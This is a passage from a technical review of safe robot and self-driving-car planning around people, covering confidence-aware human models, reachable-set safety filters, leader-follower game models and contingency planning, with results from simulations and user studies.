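Few pedestrians try to deceive a car, but an ordinary pedestrian's intent can be just as unclear, for instance when they hesitate at a kerb while looking at a phone.

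### Later tests, with learned predictors

More recent studies test newer versions of these ideas, often with neural networks. They address parts of the question, but none of those below compares exclusion with weighting at equal size.

#### Exclusion against worst-case planning

Hu compared two neural-network safety filters in 1,000 simulated encounters with the deceptive opponent. One used the car's belief to exclude some of the person's actions. The other ignored intent and guarded against every action. A run counted as safe if the car neither hit the person nor left the road.

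| Filter | Safe runs | Completed the task within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion based on belief | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Worst-case | 77.7% | 37.6% |

The worst-case filter was slower, as expected, but also less safe. This can't be true of worst-case planning in general, because a car that starts where it can escape whatever the person does, and always takes the right evasive action, will never collide. The failures must have had another cause, such as errors in the neural network or starting positions from which escape wasn't guaranteed.

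The result is still useful because designers have to use approximations for problems this large. An approximate worst-case filter no longer guarantees safety, but it is still cautious. Excluding some actions may also make the game easier for the network to learn, since the car more often has a safe response. Hu's figures don't separate these effects, and the test didn't include a planner that weighted its predictions.

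#### Exclusion against a single prediction

Yang and colleagues tested their method on an episode from recorded motorway traffic in which a driver starts to change lanes, pauses and then cuts across just as the robot car arrives. They used 11 initial time gaps between the cars and ran each three times, for 33 runs per planner.

Yang and colleagues compared their car's planner, which guards against a set of accelerations learned from each driver, with four others. Two relied on a single predicted path for each vehicle, and one of these assumed constant velocity. The third used a fixed worst-case set. The fourth used the same kind of learned set but had to find one path that was safe against all of it, whereas their planner could follow an efficient plan while keeping a safe alternative ready.

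| Planner | Collisions | Average speed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 27% | 19.9 m/s | 0.3 m |
| Single prediction, constant velocity | 18% | 20.2 m/s | 0.4 m |
| Worst-case set | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 6.5 m |
| Learned set, one plan | 0% | 14.3 m/s | 5.6 m |
| Learned set, with a safe alternative | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 1.5 m |

All three planners that accounted for a set of possibilities avoided collisions, while both that relied on a single prediction had some. The best of the three was only about 3 percent slower than the first single-prediction planner.

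The smaller set alone did not account for the speed, because the planner with a learned set and only one plan was even slower than the worst-case planner. That planner also used different optimisation software, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that how a car uses a prediction set can matter as much as the set's size.

A single prediction is also a much weaker baseline than weighted predictions, because it includes no uncertainty. A planner that assigned the sudden lane change even a 5 percent probability might have slowed down in time. The 33 runs all replayed the same manoeuvre by the same driver, so they are closer to one test with small variations than to 33 separate tests.

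Yang and colleagues directly tested one kind of wrong assumption by making the sensors noisier than assumed. With ten times the assumed noise variance, the car still had no collisions, but its average speed fell from 19.3 to 15.9 metres per second and its minimum gap grew from 1.5 to 3.8 metres. This error made the car more cautious, whereas being certain of the wrong goal makes a robot less cautious.

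#### Small sets that rarely miss

A learned predictor can greatly reduce the guarded space while missing few movements. For robot arms that work next to people, Thumm and colleagues built prediction sets with a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the sets based on the ISO 13855 speeds. The person's real position fell outside these smaller sets about once in 6,000 predictions.

The size of a set and how often it misses mean little separately, because anyone can make a set smaller by accepting more misses, or reduce the misses by making it larger. Bajcsy's comparison has the same difficulty. Thumm and colleagues measured both on test recordings from H36M, a standard collection of human movement. Their result shows how well the sets work for people who move like those in the recordings, but not for people who behave differently.

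#### People who behave unlike the training data

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) uses simulated crowds to study what happens when the model of the person is wrong. The robot surrounds each predicted position with an area of uncertainty, which grows when recent predictions have been poor. In one test, a fifth of the people could rush at up to 2 metres per second, behaviour that was absent from the robot's training.

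Every method reached its goal less often among the rushing people. The proposed method's success rate fell by 9 to 10 percentage points, compared with 13 to 19 for the other methods. In one run, two people rushed towards the robot and the areas around them became much larger. The robot escaped through the gap between these areas.

The areas of uncertainty do not explain the whole advantage. A more basic learning robot lost 17 points with them and 18 without them. As in the motorway test, it mattered how the robot used the information. The proposed robot lost slightly fewer points with the simpler of the two predictors tested, so a more sophisticated predictor didn't help either.

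Another test changed the rule the simulated people used to avoid one another. All the methods did better than under their training conditions, and the proposed robot performed almost perfectly. Its training was also a poor match for these people, but they were presumably easier to get past than the ones it had trained with.

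## Can a robot notice that its model is failing?

A robot with the wrong model often has evidence of the mistake. In the two-goal room, someone walking to the unlisted third place keeps walking in a direction that would be unlikely for a person going to either listed goal. The robot can notice this only if it also considers the hypothesis that its human model explains this person poorly.

Fisac and colleagues have the robot infer β, the number that sets how strongly the Boltzmann model favours direct steps, from the person's movements. The robot treats β as its confidence in the model. If a designer fixes β instead, the robot stays as sure of its predictions as it was at the start. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the robot predicts their path badly because the spill isn't on its map.

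### Inferring confidence from movement

The robot keeps a belief b(β) over values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action, just as it does for goals. The update has to run many times a second, so the robot considers only a few values. Fisac and colleagues used about ten, spaced on a logarithmic scale. Bajcsy later used five and still found a significant improvement over a fixed value. If the goal is also unknown, the robot can keep a joint belief over every combination of goal and β. Lu and colleagues did this for 105 combinations.

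A long spell of predictable walking could make the robot slow to notice a change, so it needs some way of forgetting. Between observations, it mixes its belief with the one it started from:

b(β) before the next observation = (1 − ε) · b(β) + ε · b₀(β)

Here b₀ is the starting belief, which usually gives every value of β the same probability, and ε is the assumed chance that β has been redrawn since the last observation. Older evidence counts for less with each update, and if the robot loses sight of the person, its belief gradually returns to b₀. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) describes a more abrupt way to discard older evidence, in which the car uses only a few recent time steps, such as two.

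### An unexpected turn

Suppose a robot considers three values of β, starts with equal belief in each and uses an ε of 0.1. The person takes 60-centimetre steps and can choose among 24 headings, 15 degrees apart. They take five steps straight towards a goal the robot knows about, then turn 90 degrees when they are about five metres short of it.

| β | Probability of a direct step | Probability of a sideways step | Belief after five direct steps | Belief after smoothing | Belief after the turn |
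|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 1% | 4% | 43% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 3.7% | 1% | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.05% | 98% | 91% | 11% |

To get the last column, the robot multiplies each smoothed belief by the probability of a sideways step, then divides each product by the sum of all three. For a β of 10, the product is 0.00042 and the sum is 0.0038, which gives 11 percent.

A single sideways step therefore cuts the robot's belief in the highest confidence from 98 to 11 percent, and a second would cut it to 0.2 percent. Without smoothing, the five direct steps would have raised that belief to 99.9 percent, and the first sideways step would have lowered it only to 89 percent.

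The robot then averages its predictions over the values of β. Its probability that the person's next step will be within 45 degrees of the goal's direction falls from 96 percent before the turn to 44 percent after it. The probability would be 29 percent for someone choosing headings at random.

### How far do the predictions spread?

As confidence falls, the predictions spread towards the full forward reachable set. Bajcsy notes that they cover the whole set at any finite β if the robot counts every position with a probability above zero. But a planner with a 1 percent cap ignores probability spread thinly across many positions. In Bajcsy's comparison, the positions above that cap filled much more of the reachable disc at a β of 0.05 than at 10, but not all of it. Their share of the disc shrank as the forecast got longer.

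This happens because a random walker doesn't get far. After ten 60-centimetre steps, each in a random direction, a person is typically about 1.9 metres from the start and has only about an 8 percent chance of being more than 3 metres away. Someone walking in a straight line covers 6 metres. A robot with low confidence in its model is therefore less prepared for a person who walks briskly to a place it doesn't know about than for one who keeps changing direction.

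Designers can reduce the gap by making the robot replan more often or by lowering the cap. Either change increases the share of the reachable set that the robot avoids until its next plan. Bajcsy cautions that even a strong guarantee for one plan would not ensure that the robot can find a safe plan later.

### The quadcopter trials

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, with 16 walks in each of three settings. They replayed the walks while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space to its own goal. One version of the drone inferred β, and the other two fixed it at 0.05 and 10. All three used the same planner. In the planner's model, the drone's speed in each direction was at most 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of the person's walking speed, so it had little chance of escaping at the last moment.

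| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, nothing in the way | similar for all three | similar for all three |
| Known goal, unmodelled coffee spill | larger with inferred β | shorter with inferred β |
| Two known goals, then an unmodelled one | similar for all three | several seconds shorter with inferred β |

With a complete model, inferring β neither helped nor hurt. The low-confidence drone performed about as well as the others, although Fisac and colleagues had expected it to be slower.

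Inferring β helped most clearly in the spill scenario, where the drone that did so was both safer and faster. The high-confidence drone came close to people because it kept predicting that they would walk straight on. The low-confidence drone also came closer than the one that inferred β, though the reason is less clear. It may be probability dilution, since spreading a prediction thinly leaves fewer positions above the 1 percent cap.

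In the last setting, people walked to two listed goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the list. Inferring β saved time but did not keep the drone further away from them.

Bajcsy also describes demonstrations with real drones. A drone with β fixed at 20 collided with a person who turned to avoid the spill, while a drone that inferred β made a small correction and avoided the person. In another demonstration, two people stepped around each other, which the model had not predicted. The predictions widened, and one of the two drones waited for a person to pass.

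The simulated trials compared inference only with two extreme fixed values of β. A designer who had to fix β would probably choose a value in between, and the trials don't show whether inference would beat a sensible choice. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone.

### What one number cannot show

The robot's confidence in its model falls only after the person has done something surprising. In the worked example, the robot predicted a direct walk until the person had turned. If the person had turned towards a robot one metre away, the correction might have come too late.

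A low β also doesn't show what the model lacks. Confidence falls slowly when the person in the two-goal room walks towards the unlisted third place, because each step is only about 1.5 times as probable with a β of 1 as with a β of 10. The ratio was about 80 for the right-angle turn.

Even the right value of β doesn't fix the forecast. After five steps, the person is 3 metres straight ahead. If the listed goals are far away, the model gives at most about a 0.2 percent probability, for any β, that the person will be inside a half-metre square around that spot. A planner with a 1 percent cap would treat the spot as free. This is again because the model draws each heading independently, which may be why inferring β did not keep the drone further from people walking to an unmodelled goal.

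A robot can become more confident in its model while it is wrong about the person's goal. When a person walks around the left side of the coffee spill to reach the right-hand goal, their steps are only 25 degrees off the direct line to the left-hand goal. Each of these steps is about twice as probable with a β of 10 as with a β of 1, so the robot becomes more confident in both the wrong goal and its model.

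A drop in confidence can still signal that the model is failing. Fisac and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to re-estimate other parts of the model, if re-estimating them continually would take too long.

Some designers set the robot's confidence in its model themselves instead of having the robot infer it. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), the designer chooses a number that determines how far the robot assumes the person could stray from the model's prediction. When the number is near zero, the robot trusts the model almost completely, and when it is very high, the robot guards against any motion. This keeps the robot from becoming overconfident after a few observations, but the designer has to judge in advance how wrong the model might be.

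Robots also need a suitable response to low confidence. *When World Models Lie* (2026) studies this for a robot arm with a learned model of its surroundings, rather than of a person. UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe, had the fewest failures but often stalled before finishing the task. The paper's own method estimates how wrong the model is in those situations, so the arm could draw back from a vase and then resume its work.

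### How long does learning take?

If a robot has to watch someone before it can correct itself, its designers need to know how long that could take. Bansal and colleagues calculate this using the same joint state of position and belief that they use for exclusion. Because the state includes the belief, calculating how soon the belief could reach 90 percent is like calculating how soon the person could reach a door.

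Bajcsy and colleagues solve the problem by working backwards from the end of the horizon, one observation at a time:

V_t(z) = min { ℓ(z), min over u of V_{t+1}(f(z, u)) }

Here z is the joint state, and f gives the next joint state after the robot sees action u. ℓ measures how far the belief is from the target, and is zero or less once the belief gets there. V is the closest the belief comes to the target in the remaining time. The inner minimum picks the person's most informative actions, so the equation gives the shortest possible learning time. Replacing that minimum with a maximum gives the longest.

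To calculate the longest time a robot could take to recognise a person's intent, the designer has to limit what the person may do. Otherwise, the calculation would include cases where the person abandons their real intent and acts only to mislead the robot. Both papers allow only actions that have a probability of at least δ for someone with that intent.

Bansal and colleagues give an example with two kinds of walker. One walks almost straight, with a standard deviation of about 6 degrees in heading, and the other chooses headings at random. The robot starts by assigning a 90 percent probability to the random kind, but the person is the kind who walks almost straight. The robot takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign a 90 percent probability to the correct kind.

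The time is shortest when the person walks exactly straight, a heading 25 times as likely for the predictable walker as for the random one. According to the paper, it is longest when the person stays about 15 degrees off the line, but a threshold of 0.3 per radian puts the limit at 13 degrees. A 13-degree heading is only about twice as likely for the predictable walker, so the robot learns little from each observation. A person who drifts steadily to one side can cause this delay without trying to deceive the robot.

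#### Learning that the model is wrong

Bajcsy and colleagues used the same method to find the shortest time in which a robot could detect that its model was failing. In their simulated bookshop, the robot assumed that people were walking to the door. It considered two values of β, 0 and 1, and observed the person about every 0.45 seconds. Starting from even odds, the minimum time it needed to become 90 percent sure that its model was failing ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person started. A person walking at 1.42 metres per second covers 3.9 metres in 2.7 seconds.

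Detection was fastest in the open space near the door, where a person can walk directly away from the door and so show that they aren't leaving. It was slowest in a cramped corner, where any path out of the corner could also be the start of a walk to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend that robots take more care around people in tight spaces. They also warn that a robot will react too slowly unless it replans at intervals shorter than the shortest detection time. Detection takes longer if the robot starts out more confident in its model.

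A robot's starting assumption also affects how quickly it learns what a person cares about. In another test in the bookshop, the robot gradually adjusted its estimate of how much a person valued reaching a goal over avoiding obstacles. When it initially assumed that the person mainly wanted to avoid obstacles, it needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that they mainly wanted to reach the goal. From a better starting point, it could learn any preference in under 2.2 seconds.

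### Waiting before committing

Once a robot knows the longest learning time for each intent, a contingency plan can guard against every intent until the longest of these times has passed, and then branch. The formula that Bansal and colleagues printed uses the shortest time instead, which could make the robot commit too early.

The wait can be too long to be useful. In the example of the two walkers, the robot would have to guard against both kinds for 11.2 seconds. If it planned six seconds ahead, like the TurtleBot, its plans would end before they could branch. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that branching after the end of the horizon is equivalent to using one plan that has to work for every intent. Most people will reveal their intent sooner than the worst case, though, and a robot that replans can commit as soon as its belief is strong enough.

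In their left-turn simulations, Bajcsy and colleagues also tested cars whose starting belief favoured either the correct goal or the wrong one. The table compares these cars with those that started with even odds. A negative gap means the cars overlapped.

| Starting belief | Average minimum gap, branching after a third of a second | Average minimum gap, branching at the computed time | Average distance left to the destination, computed time |
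|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the right goal | 0.19 m | 0.58 m | 2.3 m |
| Even | −0.76 m | 0.55 m | 3.4 m |
| Favours the wrong goal | −1.55 m | 0.54 m | 5.3 m |

With the computed time, a wrong starting belief reduced the car's progress but hardly changed the average gap. However, the standard deviation of the gap across runs was about 0.8 metres, more than the average gap, so some of these cars may have collided too.

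If a car waits too long to commit, a gap in traffic may close. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates the latest moment at which a car can branch and still reach the safe corridor for either prediction. A car can compare this deadline with the longest learning time. If the learning time ends first, the car can wait until it is sure. Otherwise, it has to give up the gap or commit while still uncertain.

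A robot planning around several people may learn one person's intent long before another's. Three people with two possible intents each give eight combinations, and a plan with a single branching point could not branch until the robot knew all three intents. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) lets the plan branch once for each person, in the order the robot expects to learn their intents. The time of each branch can depend on what the robot has learned about the other people.

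A robot can also plan without branching times. In the deception game, Hu and colleagues train a policy that takes both the positions and the robot's current belief as inputs, so the robot's response can adjust gradually as its belief changes.

### Updating the safety calculation on the road

A change in confidence also changes which actions the robot has to guard against, so it needs a new reachable set. Computing that set on a grid usually takes too long to do while driving. Nakamura and Bansal compute the sets in advance for a range of confidence levels.

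Trajectron++, the neural network used in the simulations, outputs its predictions as bell curves, and the car divides each curve's variance by β. At full confidence, β is 1 and the prediction is unchanged. At the lowest confidence allowed, β is 0.03 and the curve is nearly six times as wide. The car assigns a probability to each of these two values and uses their weighted average, so β can fall anywhere between them.

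The car then cuts off the tails of each bell curve to get limits on the other driver's steering and acceleration. Nakamura and Bansal treat these limits as extra state variables that stay constant during a forecast. This makes the problem 14-dimensional, too large to solve on a grid, so before the car sets off, they train DeepReach to approximate the solution. While driving, the car looks up the reachable set for the current limits and checks it for a collision in about 4 milliseconds.

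In the U-turn test, the car was travelling at 21 metres per second and needed 22 metres to stop with its strongest braking. It detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line with confidence updates, but only 10 metres before it without them. In a second test, another driver ran a stop sign while the cars around them stayed put, and Trajectron++ predicted that this driver would stay put too. The car detected the danger 48 metres before the line with confidence updates and 6 metres before it without them. In both tests, only the version without updates crashed.

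The guarantee covers only part of the network's predicted distribution. Nakamura and Bansal keep the central 7.5 percent of each bell curve, a value chosen to match the size of the sets in the original work on Trajectron++. At the lowest confidence, the curve is wider and its central 7.5 percent covers about 41 percent of the network's original distribution, so the car still excludes more than half of it at any one moment. The reachable sets are still large because the calculation lets the other driver hold the most extreme allowed steering and acceleration for three seconds. Nakamura and Bansal also tuned the lowest confidence by hand until the car behaved safely in these two scenarios, so its success in them is weak evidence of how it would perform in others.

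## What changes when the person reacts to the robot?

In the two-goal room, the person walks to a goal as though the robot weren't there. Drivers rarely ignore each other this way. When a car is about to join a roundabout, an oncoming driver may slow down to let it in or speed up to get past first, and often decides after seeing what the car does.

A human model that leaves out the person's reaction to the robot can make the robot too cautious. Suppose the model assumes that a driver wants only to get home quickly, so keeping speed has a value of 0 and slowing down has a value of −1. With a β of 20, the Boltzmann model gives slowing down a probability of about one in 500 million. If the driver slows down to make room, the robot can treat this only as evidence that its model fits the driver badly. Its confidence in the model falls and its predictions spread out, so it guards against a polite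 driver as if they were erratic.

The result can look like the freezing robot problem, even without a crowd. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that creeps across a junction.

### Leaders and followers

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a *leader* chooses an action while allowing for how a *follower* will respond to it. The table gives made-up rewards for an oncoming driver at the roundabout.

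| Oncoming driver | Robot goes first | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps speed | −10 | 0 |
| Slows down | −1 | −2 |

A follower takes the robot's plan as given. If the robot plans to go first, the follower compares −10 for keeping speed with −1 for slowing down, and with a β of 1 the chance of keeping speed is about 1 in 8,000. A leader assumes that the robot will adapt, waiting if the leader keeps speed and going if the leader slows down. The leader therefore compares 0 for keeping speed with −1 for slowing down, and keeps speed 73 percent of the time.

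The general formulas have the same form as the Boltzmann model:

follower: P(u | x, a) is proportional to exp(β · R(x, u, a))

leader: P(u | x) is proportional to exp(β · R(x, u, a*(u)))

Here u is the driver's sequence of actions over the next two seconds, a is the robot's, and a*(u) is the robot's best response to u. R is the driver's total reward, which combines speed, comfort, staying in lane, progress and avoiding a collision. Tian and colleagues used recordings of human driving to estimate how much weight drivers give to each.

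Some controllers, such as the one in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), take the role as an input. Tian and colleagues instead have the robot infer the role together with β. The robot keeps a belief over the six combinations of two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), and updates it by Bayes' rule.

If the robot in the example starts with equal belief in all six hypotheses and plans to go first, seeing the driver slow down raises its belief that the driver is a follower from 50 to 78 percent. A second such observation raises it to 89 percent. Movements that fit neither role shift the robot's belief towards low values of β.

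### A tube that depends on the robot's plan

The robot uses this belief to shrink the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which it cannot be sure of avoiding a collision. It lists trajectories that the driver might follow, averages the six models to get the probability of each trajectory, and discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less.

The robot takes the strongest braking, the strongest acceleration and the sharpest turn in each direction from the remaining trajectories and uses them as limits. It guards equally against everything the driver could do within those limits, including braking at the limit for the full two seconds, even if the likely trajectories include such hard braking only for a moment. This gives the robot some protection against errors in the model. Tian and colleagues computed tubes for many limits beforehand, so the car's safety filter only has to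 look up the right one.

When β is low, the trajectories are about equally likely and the robot should exclude none of them, which restores the full tube. This fails if the list has 1,000 or more trajectories, because each would have a probability of 0.001 or less when all are equally likely, and the robot would discard them all.

Because a follower responds to the robot, the actions the robot excludes depend on what it plans to do. In the roundabout example, a follower with a β of 1 has an 88 percent chance of keeping speed if the robot plans to wait. If the robot plans to go first, the chance drops to about 0.01 percent, which is below the threshold. So when the robot decides to pull out, it stops guarding against the action that would make pulling out dangerous. That is reasonable if the driver is watching and willing to give way, but not if they are looking at a phone. The robot has to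 use its estimate of β to tell these cases apart in time.

### Attentive and distracted drivers

Tian and colleagues compared the smaller tube with the full one in simulations of a roundabout and a motorway lane change. Some simulated drivers followed the game model closely, some followed it with errors, and some were distracted and held their controls constant. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which the safety filter overrode the car's planner, averaged over 20 interactions per condition.

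| Scenario | Driver | Full tube | Tube based on role and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | fits the model | 23.3% | 4.7% |
| Roundabout | fits with errors | 29.8% | 7.3% |
| Roundabout | distracted | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| Motorway | fits the model | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| Motorway | fits with errors | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Motorway | distracted | 64.8% | 62.3% |

Neither method had a collision. The planner always assumed that the other driver would follow, which was sometimes wrong, so the filter also had to handle those errors. The smaller tube raised the robot car's total reward at the roundabout by about 28 percent when the drivers fitted the model. It made almost no difference with distracted drivers, as intended, because the robot had stopped relying on the model.

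Twenty interactions without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since the collision rate could be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. The tests are better evidence of which parts of the method matter.

When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate but left the roles in place, the car collided with distracted drivers in five of 20 interactions at the roundabout. The filter intervened in only 11.3 percent of time steps because the car kept excluding actions that these drivers were taking.

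Another test kept the confidence estimate but used a model of a driver who ignores the robot. The robot had no collisions with drivers who fitted the game model, but the filter overrode the planner in 24.7 percent of time steps, slightly more than with the full tube. The robot made the same mistake as with the polite driver, treating people's reactions to it as a sign that its model was failing and going back to guarding against almost everything.

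The distracted drivers were easy to predict because they held their controls constant. A robot that assumed constant controls could have excluded most other actions, but a low β does not identify a better model.

#### Two hundred recorded encounters

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 two-car encounters from recorded traffic. They treated one car in each pair as the robot and checked how often the encounter entered each tube. For comparison, they built the smallest tube their method could produce, based on how the other driver actually went on to accelerate and turn.

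Compared with the full tube, the tube based on role and confidence was closer in size to this smallest tube and flagged fewer encounters as unsafe. The recorded drivers sometimes entered even the smallest tube, so it was still more conservative than their actual driving. One reason is that it is calculated as if the other driver were an adversary, although one with limited controls.

The replay is good evidence that the full tube raises alarms in ordinary traffic. It is weaker evidence about whether the smaller tube would detect real danger, because the drivers in the recordings had already handled each encounter themselves. Also, neither driver could react to an intervention by the filter.

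### Do people lead and follow?

A game model is useful only if drivers behave roughly as it predicts. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, tested this with nine pairs of drivers. Each person controlled the speed of one car on a screen as two lanes merged into one. The two drivers couldn't see or hear each other, and neither had right of way. The cars would collide unless one of them changed speed.

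The cars' starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. In five of the ten uneven starting arrangements that Siebinga and colleagues tested, the same car went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision, whoever was driving. Most drivers also began with compatible actions, with one speeding up and the other slowing down as soon as they had control. This supports the idea of roles, but suggests that a robot could often predict them from the starting positions and speeds, before watching the driver. A robot that starts with equal belief in each role ignores that information.

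Other results fit the game model less well. The drivers chose a level of acceleration and kept to it until something prompted a new decision, rather than continually adjusting their speed to get the best outcome. Siebinga and colleagues therefore advise caution in using game theory to predict drivers.

Over a two-second window, the robot's confidence estimate might not distinguish distracted drivers from attentive ones. The distracted drivers that Tian and colleagues simulated held their controls constant, and attentive people apparently do the same between decisions. A robot that confused the two would be too cautious with an attentive driver or, if it treated steady driving as a sign of cooperation, too bold with a distracted one.

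The experiment was much simpler than real merging. People saw the road from above and couldn't steer, and each pair merged 110 times, so they had many chances to learn each other's habits. Even so, 28 of the 990 trials ended in a collision, which shows that two attentive people can misread each other.

#### When roles change

People can also change roles partway through. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, assume that a driver watches the robot, forms a belief about its role and tends to take the opposite one:

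P(driver leads) = driver's belief that the robot follows

The driver leans towards one role, leader or follower, but the chance of switching to it can also depend on the traffic. Both cars may hold the same role for a while. They risk a collision if both lead, and each may wait for the other if both follow.

Like Trautman, He and colleagues avoid planning around a fixed prediction of what the person will do. Their planner considers the driver's current role and the role the driver might take after seeing the robot's next few moves, which gives four branches. It can choose those moves partly to persuade the driver to give way, subject to a cap on the probability of a collision. But the planner relies on an estimate of how readily drivers change roles, and if that estimate is too high, the robot will push in front of people who aren't going to yield.

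### How much does influence save?

In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) measured the benefit of predicting reactions separately from the benefit of excluding actions. They simulated a robot arm and a human arm reaching for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated person preferred not to take the same kind of object as the robot, and switched if the robot seemed to be reaching for the kind they had chosen.

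A neural network predicted the person's next second of movement, using the robot's plan for the next two seconds as one of its inputs. The robot excluded unlikely movements and guarded against the rest. Pandya and colleagues compared this robot with one whose predictor didn't receive the plan and another that excluded nothing. They tested each robot in 1,000 trials.

| Robot | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
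|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against every action | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Excludes actions, predictor ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Excludes actions, predictor uses the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

Excluding implausible actions saved hardly any time until the predictions took the robot's plan into account. The robot could then reach for a bottle straight away and rely on the person choosing a mug. Collisions rose from 14 to 19 in 1,000 trials, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

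The predictions that used the robot's plan also allowed for a much smaller range of human actions, about 8 units for each joint compared with 12 to 13 without it, out of a possible 20. Most of this reduction came when the person was not changing their goal. Around a change of goal, the ranges were nearly the same, at roughly 13 and 14. Using the plan therefore helped mainly by showing when the person was unlikely to change their goal.

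Pandya and colleagues also tested the robot with people who broke the rule. With a stubborn person who never changed goals, it collided in only 1.8 percent of trials. The robot at first tried to influence the person and then backed off, because it had not excluded the possibility that the person would keep the same goal. With a person who deliberately went for whichever goal the robot seemed to be heading for, the collision rate rose to 3.8 percent. That behaviour was the opposite of what the network had learned, so the robot had excluded some of the person's actual movements.

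#### Who should give way?

People can adapt to a robot that does not adapt to them. In *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023), 21 people used one hand to move an on-screen figure and collect diamonds alongside a virtual robot. One version of the robot always went for the nearest diamond. Another inferred the person's choice and avoided it. A third usually left the person's choice alone, but tried to influence it when low model confidence suggested the person was undecided.

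| Robot | Diamonds collected by the team | Average hesitation by the person | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest diamond | 18.9 | 0.95 s | 19% |
| Avoids the person's inferred choice | 15.2 | 1.2 s | 33% |
| Switches between the two aims | 17.1 | 0.87 s | 47% |

Teams scored highest with the robot that ignored the person, probably because people could see at once where it was going and choose something else. They scored lowest when the robot waited to work out what the person wanted. But few people liked the robot that ignored them best, and many said they changed their choice because of it.

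A robot that commits early can therefore be efficient because people can easily tell what it will do. But the consequences of a mistake in this game were tiny compared with those of a collision on a road. In the study's simulations, the same robot and a stubborn partner reached an average of only 3.2 goals, compared with 8.6 for the robot that switched aims.

### Counting on learning more

Tian and colleagues recompute the tube as the robot's belief changes, but each calculation treats the driver's current limits as fixed. A robot that is unsure of a person's intent now will often know more in a second, and can plan on this. In their deception game, Hu and colleagues do so by adding the robot's belief to the pursuit game between robot and person. The resulting *belief-space safety filter* uses the equation:

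W(z) = min { c(x), max over a of min over u in U(z) of W(F(z, a, u)) }

Here z is the joint state, which consists of the physical state x and the belief. The safety margin c(x) is negative if the robot has hit someone or left the road. F gives the next joint state after the robot takes action a and the person takes action u. The set U(z) contains every action available to a person with any intent that the robot still considers likely enough, for example at least 20 percent. W is the smallest margin that will occur if the robot does its best to keep the margin large and the person does their best to make it small, so the robot is safe wherever W is zero or more.

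The belief-augmented reachable set of Bansal and colleagues also tracks how the belief may change, but it only gives the robot a region to avoid. In this game, the robot can respond to what it learns and choose actions that make the person reveal something about their intent.

#### Making the person show their intent

In the earlier simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian or Segway rider, the pedestrian can cross in either direction at up to 2 metres per second. The rider can move only forwards, but at up to 8 metres per second.

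The simulated person is trying to cause a collision, and for 4.4 seconds alternates between actions typical of a pedestrian and actions typical of a rider. The car then steers to one side. To intercept it, the person has to move backwards, which only a pedestrian can do. The car can now rule out a rider, so it turns the other way and passes in front of the pedestrian, who can move forwards at no more than 2 metres per second.

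#### Allowing an intent back in

The robot considers an excluded intent again as soon as its probability rises above the threshold, and the calculation of W allows for this in advance. Hu and colleagues show the value of doing so in a simulation where the car initially assigns a 92 percent probability to the person not crossing the road and 1 percent to each of eight other destinations, below the simulation's 5 percent threshold.

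When the person crosses anyway, a planner that permanently discards unlikely intents collides with them after 6.7 seconds, and one that considers only the most likely intent collides after 6.2 seconds. A worst-case planner stops and fails to get through within ten seconds. As evidence accumulates, the belief-space filter restores the destinations it had excluded, and the car passes safely even though the person violates the filter's assumptions by turning back abruptly. This is a single example, and the outcome could be different with less room.

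### The condition for safety

The safety guarantee that Hu and colleagues prove requires the person's next action to be in U(z) at every step, the robot to start in a state where W is zero or more, and W to be the exact solution of the game.

The robot can meet this condition without identifying the correct intent. A pedestrian and a Segway rider can both move forwards at 1 metre per second, so the car can exclude the possibility of a rider without harm as long as the person does only things a pedestrian could do. The condition fails when a rider does something only a rider can do while the car still excludes that possibility as too unlikely.

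#### How to keep a belief even

A person can delay exclusion by choosing actions that fit both types equally well. The car compares the person's speed with a bell curve for each type, centred on the middle of that type's range. The pedestrian's curve is centred on standing still and the rider's on 4 metres per second forwards. If both curves have the same spread, a speed of 2 metres per second forwards is equally probable under each, and the car can't learn which type the person is, however long they keep moving at that speed.

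A car that splits its belief evenly between the types only gives up space, while wrongly excluding a type is dangerous. A person can unintentionally cause the car to make that mistake.

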